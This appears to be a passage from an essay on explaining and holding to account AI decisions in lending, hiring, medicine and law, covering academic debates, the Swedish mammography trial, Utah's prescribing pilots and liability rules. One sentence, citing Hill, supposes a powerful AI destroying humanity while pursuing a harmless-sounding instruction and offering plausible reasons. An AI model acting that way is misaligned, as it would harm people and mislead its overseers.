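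A loan officer who knows that her manager hates risk may therefore learn to write good refusals instead of making good decisions. The prospect of questions affects a scorecard's developers but not the scorecard itself. To get the benefit that Lerner and Tetlock describe, a bank should tell developers, before they choose a model, that they will have to defend it to validators whose preferences they can't guess. This is again a different demand, because it applies to people and takes effect months before the first applicant appears. Telling a language model to justify itself is a weaker substitute, since it didn't reliably make decisions fairer in the hiring experiments.

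### The dispute over a double standard

People seem to want more transparency from algorithms than from each other. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, describes experiments by Bonezzi and colleagues which suggest this is because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. Bonezzi's team thinks people project their own way of deciding onto a doctor or judge more readily than onto an algorithm.

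Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that it is usually unjustified to demand more transparency from AI systems than from people. Lenders and judges rely on hunches whose causes they can't observe. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's finding that a witness is lying, and nobody expects the judge to explain what happened in her brain. People accept reasons expressed as beliefs and aims, such as that a woman stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house. Zerilli and colleagues would accept explanations of AI decisions at a similar level, such as which factors counted and what would have changed the result. The standard should be higher when more is at stake, whether a person or an AI system makes the decision.

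Zerilli and colleagues cite a 1978 photocopier experiment by Langer and colleagues to show that people don't examine reasons very closely, but the results fit the idea that people examine reasons more closely when more is at stake. For people with five pages to copy, adding the empty reason "because I have to make copies" to a request to jump the queue raised the success rate from 60% to 93%. For people with 20 pages, the empty reason made no difference, and only a real reason helped.

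The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard for explaining human and software decisions in 2022. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed off Indonesia in 2018, killing 189 people. Flight-control software pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor showed it too high. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high wouldn't help anyone prevent another crash. Engineers needed to know that the design relied on a single sensor. People can inspect and change the design of software far more easily than the design of a brain, so Günther and Kasirzadeh think people are also more responsible for how software is designed. They add that some models combine inputs, such as the colours of individual pixels, in ways that no everyday belief describes.

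Their example mainly justifies higher demands by investigators and supervisors. A borrower who is refused a loan rarely needs the engineering details, as long as someone independent can get them.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people are, but replies that what remains hidden is different. Human thinking is opaque in ways that are fairly stable and similar from person to person, because people evolved slowly in similar environments. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data. A loan officer's prejudices are probably ones that the law already forbids, while a model may discriminate in new ways and hide it in new ways. Hill also mentions the fear that a powerful AI might destroy humanity while pursuing a harmless-sounding instruction, and points out that plausible reasons from such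 a system would not reassure anyone who took the danger seriously.

Hill's argument supports demanding more of new and changing systems. It is much weaker for a scorecard that a bank has used unchanged for fifteen years, which may well be more predictable than loan officers are. Hill can accept this, since he thinks stability, uniformity and safety matter whether the decision-maker is a person or a machine.

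Zerilli and colleagues also assume that an AI explanation can do the same job as a person's reasons. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) denies this for black-box models. Someone who gives reasons for a decision should be able to say why those reasons counted in its favour, which assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs. On this view, a list of Shapley values describes causes rather than reasons. If a bank presents the list as the model's reasons, customers and staff may expect too much of it and rely too heavily on the model.

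Buijsman's *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues against the common view that AI needn't explain itself because people explain their own decisions badly. He says that even an imperfect explanation gives others something to judge, and that people probably wouldn't put so much effort into explaining important decisions if it achieved nothing. He also accepts the procedural arguments for a hearing and for self-advocacy, which hold even if explanations don't improve results. Publishing a system's goals and error rates only partly satisfies these arguments, because it helps people challenge the system as a whole but not the reasoning in their own case.

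In Buijsman's view, the decision must be explainable, but the tools behind it may stay opaque if the person who decides has sufficient reasons of her own. He gives the example of a system that suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor then makes the diagnosis from test results that she understands. This approach avoids part of the dispute by comparing a hospital that uses AI with one that doesn't, rather than a model with a brain.

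### A reason as a commitment

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in 1995 that people who give a reason for a decision also commit themselves in other cases, because a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. Suppose a loan officer refuses a woman because she has been in her job for less than a year. If the officer then approves a man who has been in his for eight months, the woman can ask why. The officer must find a relevant difference between them or admit that the reason was a bad one.

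Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls the principle that like cases deserve like treatment almost empty unless someone says what makes cases alike. The officer does this when she gives her reason, but the reason can also commit her to more than she intended. For example, a rule against sleeping in a railway station, which Schauer discusses in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009), would also cover a tired businessman who nods off while waiting for his train. Her commitment is therefore provisional, and she can depart from it if she explains why.

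People also adjust their behaviour to match the reasons they have given. The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that when people describe their own minds, they partly commit themselves to living up to the description. Later experiments that misled people about their own choices fit this idea. In a 2018 study, Strandberg and colleagues gave people false feedback about their answers to political questions. Many accepted it, and their attitudes were still shifted a week later, especially if they had argued for the position falsely attributed to them. A reason that was false when given can thus become true of later decisions, but this doesn't help the applicant who first received it.

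Software that explains a model's decisions doesn't normally change the model. If the software lists short employment as the main reason for a refusal, the model can still approve the next applicant with equally short employment because other inputs outweigh it. A language model that assesses each application separately may have no record of the reasons it gave earlier. However, a scorecard treats identical files identically, and no group of loan officers can be that consistent.

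The demand on AI should be different from the demand on a loan officer. The lender has to commit to applying the stated reasons for refusals consistently, since the model can't be bound by a commitment. A lender can store the reasons from all its refusal notices and search for approved applicants to whom the same reasons applied. For each one it finds, it should be able to point to a relevant difference or correct the decision. A loan officer could do this only for the cases she remembers.

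### Questioning, shame and punishment

A hostile lawyer can question a doctor about her reasons for a treatment. The doctor risks embarrassment if she contradicts herself, prosecution if she lies under oath, and perhaps the loss of her licence. A language model can also answer a lawyer's questions, but it faces none of these risks.

The comparison makes people look more accountable than they are, however, because some of the most powerful human decision-makers never face such questions. In 1941, in *United States v. Morgan*, the U.S. Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet member about how he had reached an official decision, and compared him to a judge, who cannot be questioned in this way. The rule protects officials' independence. A model has no independence or privacy of that kind, so the law can demand more access to its workings than to a judge's thinking. Other people's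 data and a company's trade secrets still need protection, but a confidentiality order can usually provide it.

Zerilli and colleagues consider whether AI should be more transparent because nobody can punish it. They answer that punishment exists to counter bad motives, which machines don't have. This is reasonable for a scorecard, but the company that uses the scorecard has motives. An insurer saves money when a tool predicts short recoveries, even if nobody designed it to do that. In Bovens's terms, the actor is the insurer, not its software. We have no reason to demand remorse from software, so we can ask less of it in this respect. But the company should be held to at least the standard that would apply if its own staff had made every prediction.

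### Running the same case again

In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers for discrimination by answering job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés. Those with typically white names received about 50% more calls from employers than those with typically Black names. This was strong evidence of discrimination among the employers as a group. It couldn't show that a particular employer would have called a particular applicant under another name, because an employer who has already read a résumé can't judge it afresh.

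An investigator can come close to testing whether an applicant's sex affected a model's decision by changing only the name and running the case again. This justifies demanding more of AI than of people. It would be pointless to order a loan officer to prove that she would still have refused a man if he had been a woman, but it is reasonable to order a bank to test this on its model.

The bank can comply only if it kept the file and the model. Deleting data saves storage and protects privacy, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out. But a court may already assume that lost evidence would have hurt the party that should have kept it, and poor record-keeping can itself create liability. If courts applied these rules to AI decisions, a bank would gain nothing by deleting a file that could hurt its case. A bank that must keep sensitive data for testing should also have to stop its lending staff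 from using that data.

### One error in every case

Suppose a bank has 200 loan officers who each decide 500 applications a year. If one of them distrusts people who have recently changed jobs, that bias could affect up to 500 applications a year, and a colleague might approve the people that officer rejects. If the bank replaces all the officers with a model that has the same bias, it could affect up to 100,000.

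The problem is worse if competing lenders use the same model. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three refuse a good applicant is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. If all three use the same model with the same data, the chance is one in ten. Real lenders fall in between, but an applicant gains less from trying another bank when the banks' models are more alike.

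Zerilli and colleagues doubt that scale distinguishes machines from human decision-makers, since a supreme court's ruling also affects everyone in similar circumstances. But a supreme court hears both sides and publishes its reasons. By their own principle that the standard should rise with the stakes, a model that decides 100,000 loan applications should face much stricter scrutiny than one loan officer.

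Sending more letters to applicants wouldn't reliably expose a fault in the bank's model, because each letter can look sensible even when all of them share the fault. A model used at large scale calls for a stricter and earlier check, in which someone independent examines an account of how it works in general before the bank uses it. Once somebody finds a fault, though, the bank can correct it for every later applicant at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of 200 human decision-makers.

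### Who has to answer

Suppose a hospital's sepsis alarm fails to warn staff about a patient, who dies. The doctor says no alarm sounded. The hospital says it used the threshold the developer recommended. The developer says the hospital's records system sent temperatures in the wrong unit. All three may be telling the truth, and the family still has no explanation of the death.

Long before AI, large organisations had difficulty assigning responsibility for decisions that involved many people. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. AI makes it harder because the people involved often work for different companies, separated by contracts and trade secrets. Blame may also fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

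A human user may also contribute less than the organisation claims. Buijsman describes a study in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time did worse than those whose AI was right 75% of the time, because they put in less effort. Someone who has largely stopped checking can't give much of a reason for the decision. Buijsman notes that when something goes wrong, the user can then shift the blame to the AI system, and if the system is opaque, nobody may be able to say why it made the mistake.

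When responsibility is divided among several organisations, the affected person should need to ask only one of them for an explanation, normally the deployer, which chose the system and knows her case. The deployer should have to get whatever it needs from the developer and its own staff, and should answer for the decision even if they refuse to help. A family could then ask for an explanation without first finding out which of three organisations mixed up the temperatures.

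Organisations can also arrange the work so that a person can explain the decision. Buijsman's example is a health insurer whose AI can approve claims but not reject them. The insurer pays high-scoring claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance and pay a sizeable share. Everyone whose claim fails can get an explanation from the person who rejected it. But the software still determines which claims employees review. If it sends them older patients' claims more often, those patients will wait longer and probably receive more rejections, even if there is a good reason for each one. The insurer would therefore also have to explain how the software sorts claims.

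## Accountability through testing, outcomes and liability

If an insurer's software sends older patients' claims to the slower queue more often, a description of how it sorts claims may not reveal this. Counting the claims would. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore compare explanation with two other tools for holding organisations to account for their AI systems, which are statistical evidence about results and mathematical proof that a system follows certain rules. For a lender's model, the comparison looks roughly like this:

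| Tool | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why the model refused one applicant | Whether it refuses too many good borrowers overall |
| Statistical evidence | How often it is wrong, and for which groups | Whether it wronged a particular applicant |
| Proof | That a rule holds for every possible applicant | Whether the rule is a good one |

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to a lender, and the two groups are equally likely to repay. The lender approves 600 men and 420 women, a gap that would almost never occur by chance. The gap would not be visible in any single refusal letter. The lender refuses one woman because she has too little savings and another because she has changed jobs, and it refuses some men for the same reasons.

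At the men's approval rate, 600 women would have got loans, so about 180 of the 580 refused women lost a loan because of the difference in treatment. These figures don't show which 180, so each refused woman has a 31% chance (180/580) of being one of them. An American civil court normally requires a claim to be more likely true than not, so with no other evidence all 580 women would lose their individual cases, including the 180 or so whose claims were true.

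Statistics also require an outcome that people can define and count, and enough time for it to happen. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think explanation works better when the goal is hard to specify or the inputs may be wrong. If a lender's file on an applicant contains a stranger's bankruptcy, the mistake will hardly affect the lender's default rate, but the applicant will notice it immediately if she sees "bankruptcy" among the reasons for the decision.

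A proof covers even cases that nobody has tested. A lender can prove that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score. A city can prove that a housing lottery gives everyone the same chance, and then the losers need no further explanation. But a proof requires an exact goal, and nobody has an exact definition of a fair prison sentence. Proofs also depend on their assumptions. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give encryption as an example of accountability through proof, but most proofs about encryption assume that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve.

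### London's case for tested accuracy

Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should rely on test results more than on explanations. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand nearly all the causes involved, but medical knowledge is much patchier. London compares accurate black boxes to drugs that work for unknown reasons, such as lithium.

Doctors have also harmed patients by acting on convincing explanations. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was wrong. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". He concludes that if a black box diagnoses disease more accurately than a model doctors can follow, insisting on the simpler model will harm some patients.

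He attaches conditions, though. Developers should specify the exact task they have tested a system for, and hospitals should use it only for that task. Researchers should also compare the system with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health.

Critics reply that a prediction helps patients only if doctors act on it, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Suppose doctors alone get 80% of diagnoses right. A black box gets 92% right but they follow it only half the time, while a readable model gets 88% right and they follow it nine times out of ten. If they choose at random when to follow each one, the results are:

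black box: 0.5 × 92% + 0.5 × 80% = 86%

readable model: 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 80% = 87.2%

The less accurate model would then help more patients. London could accept this, because the kind of trial he wants would reveal it. The advantage of a readable model also depends on doctors following it when it is right. Explanations did little to help clinicians reject bad advice in the experiments with chest X-rays.

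A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia is a harder case for London. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that it rated people with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This was true of the hospital records, because doctors usually sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide who could go home would have put those patients in danger. Testing the model on more old records would not have exposed the problem, because those records would have contained the same pattern.

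London answers that the model accurately predicted deaths under existing care, and that the error would be using it for a different decision. He is right, but someone has to notice the difference. A trial might reveal it only after asthma patients had died, whereas a doctor who could read the model might object before the trial began.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. Two recent programmes, one in Sweden and one in Utah, differ in whether the AI acts autonomously.

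### The Swedish mammography trial

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard method or screening with AI. The software sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist or two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers. The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it provides little evidence of how the software would perform alone.

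Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a negative result, so the extra detection did not come with more false alarms.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI (about 82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (about 93). That is 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard.

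The percentages of cancers found need some care too. They come from this formula:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, calculated from the published rates. That is about 80 more, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. Some of the additional cancers would have appeared later, and early treatment may have helped those women. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm. Only longer follow-up can show how many were of each kind.

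Still, this is much better evidence for using the software than a set of plausible highlighted images, and obtaining it didn't require anyone to explain individual readings. It doesn't help a woman whose cancer was missed, because someone has to look at her images again to find out whether the radiologists should have seen it.

A system that performs well in one place may also perform worse in another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, which reviews studies from 2015 to 2025, reports that software working alone gives a higher score to a random woman with cancer than to a random woman without it about 89% of the time on average. In a new setting, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 96%. The review recommends that each screening programme test the software on its own patients. Differences in scanners, patients and software versions weaken London's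 comparison between models and drugs, since lithium is the same substance in every hospital.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Radiologists stayed involved throughout the Swedish trial. In Utah, an app from Nolla Health can eventually prescribe acne creams and gels to adults without a doctor's prior approval. It uses structured medical information and photographs of the face to choose from a fixed list of treatments.

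ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the 500 patients in the second stage, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a sample each week. The pilot ends in October 2027.

The state's own account, in the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, differs in some details. Under the rules it describes, two doctors must approve each prescription at first, and later at least 10% of prescriptions must be checked each month. To move beyond the first stage, a company must show that doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and that the AI has never missed a "hard stop", such as a pregnancy, at which it must either refuse to prescribe or hand the case to a doctor. For a separate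 pilot that renews psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce set the threshold at over 98% for the first 250 requests and over 99% for the next 1,000.

Hospitals loosen their supervision of junior doctors in a similar way, but a senior doctor also asks the junior for reasons. Suppose a junior doctor mistakes rosacea for acne and prescribes azelaic acid. The cream treats both conditions, so the prescription is fine, but his explanation reveals a mistake that could harm the next patient. If an AI made the same mistake, reviewers who compared only its prescriptions with a doctor's would record agreement. A software update can also change an AI's behavior overnight, so a company that makes a major update should have to return to the first stage.

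The early stages are also too small to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of the AI's prescriptions were dangerous, there would be about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of seeing none among 100 patients. Even if 600 patients received no dangerous prescriptions, the true rate could plausibly be 0.5%. In the final stage, if reviewers check a random 10% of prescriptions and an error affects five patients, they have a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of missing all five.

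These risks may be acceptable for acne cream, but Utah began with a pilot in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot. The board had learned of it only after the system went live, and argued that every renewal needs a fresh check for side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. State officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objected that human review in such pilots would later become only occasional.

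The state has since tightened the Doctronic agreement. The AI could originally move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total, which might have included only a few for some drugs. It now needs 250 in each group of medicines. The state also removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list.

Utah has safeguards besides testing. A licensed doctor's name is on every prescription, patients can still sue for malpractice, and companies must have insurance or cover the risk themselves. If a severe adverse event occurs in a pilot like Nolla's, doctors must go back to reviewing everything. But Utah can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needed federal permission. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it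 does not plan to intervene in renewals.

### Testing a lender's results for discrimination

The lender that approved 600 men and 420 women may not have intended to treat women differently. Its model might deduct points for part-time work, which more women do. American lawyers call this disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group more than others. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating people differently because of their sex, race or another protected characteristic.

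An investigator might first divide the women's approval rate, 0.42, by the men's, 0.60, which gives 0.7. US hiring guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and lenders often borrow that threshold. A low ratio doesn't prove that a practice is unlawful. Under the old commentary on Regulation B, a lender could defend the practice if it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a way that had less unequal effects.

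Suppose the lender retrains its model without the information about part-time work, and the new model predicts defaults just as well and approves 550 of the women. The lender would have found it very hard to defend the old model, so the test gave lenders a good reason to look for a fairer one.

The CFPB removed the disparate impact test from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* sets out the agency's reasoning. The Supreme Court allows disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act because the act forbids conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home, which refers to effects. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" sex, race and other characteristics, which the CFPB reads as referring to the lender's intent.

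The National Consumer Law Center replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the Act on a 1971 employment ruling that had recognised such claims under the same wording. Regulation B had also included the test since 1977. Courts have the final say on what the Act means, and no federal appeals court has clearly settled the question. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the rule.

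Under the new rule, a woman whom the lender refuses because she works part-time still gets a notice, and the notice may be accurate. Previously, she could have argued that the lender had no good enough reason to use that factor. Now Regulation B supports her only if the lender used part-time work as a stand-in for sex and intended to disadvantage women, which is very hard to show when software selected the factor from a thousand others during training. Even an accurate notice therefore doesn't help her challenge the lender's use of the factor. The change would not have protected the Finnish lender, whose scoring service openly gave men fewer points, because that is disparate treatment.

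Lenders also have less reason to look for unequal effects. The CFPB still allows them to monitor results by group, and Husch Blackwell advises them to continue because other laws take unequal effects into account. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home or used to improve one. The housing department has proposed repealing its regulation on disparate impact, but the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on the Act would still stand. For car loans and credit cards, borrowers have to rely on state law, which is strong in places such as Massachusetts, New York and California. Whether the part-time worker can challenge her refusal may therefore depend on where she lives and the type of loan she applied for.

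### Paying for harm without explaining it

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm whatever its reasons, which gives it an incentive to prevent the harm. Suppose an AI-controlled pump gives one patient in 10,000 a serious overdose, and the average compensation is 500,000 dollars. The manufacturer's expected cost is 50 dollars per patient. It would save money if it could prevent the overdoses for less than that, whether through better testing, a simpler model or an alarm. Nobody has to explain an overdose for this incentive to work. Doshi-Velez and colleagues pair strict liability with statistical evidence because both are based on results.

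The patient still has to show that the pump caused her injury. This is fairly easy if it gave her ten times the right dose, but much harder if an alarm failed to warn of an infection that might have harmed her anyway. Technical questions also often return in American law, because many states require a person who challenges a product's design to show that a safer design was feasible. American courts have also often hesitated to treat software as a product.

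The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the pump's logs and test results. The court must protect trade secrets and limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate. It can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

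The court must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Even when the company discloses everything, technical complexity may make it excessively difficult for the patient to prove a defect or its link to the injury. The court must then presume whichever she cannot prove, as long as she shows that it is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a link that she could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system.

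The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but to do so it may need to explain the system. A manufacturer that sells a black box therefore bears much of the risk that nobody can explain what went wrong. This gives it a reason to keep good records and understand its product, even though the directive gives the patient no general right to an explanation.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial loss don't qualify by themselves, so someone wrongly refused a loan can't claim under it on those grounds. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A borrower seeking compensation must therefore rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, and may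 first need an explanation of the decision to find out whether she has a claim.
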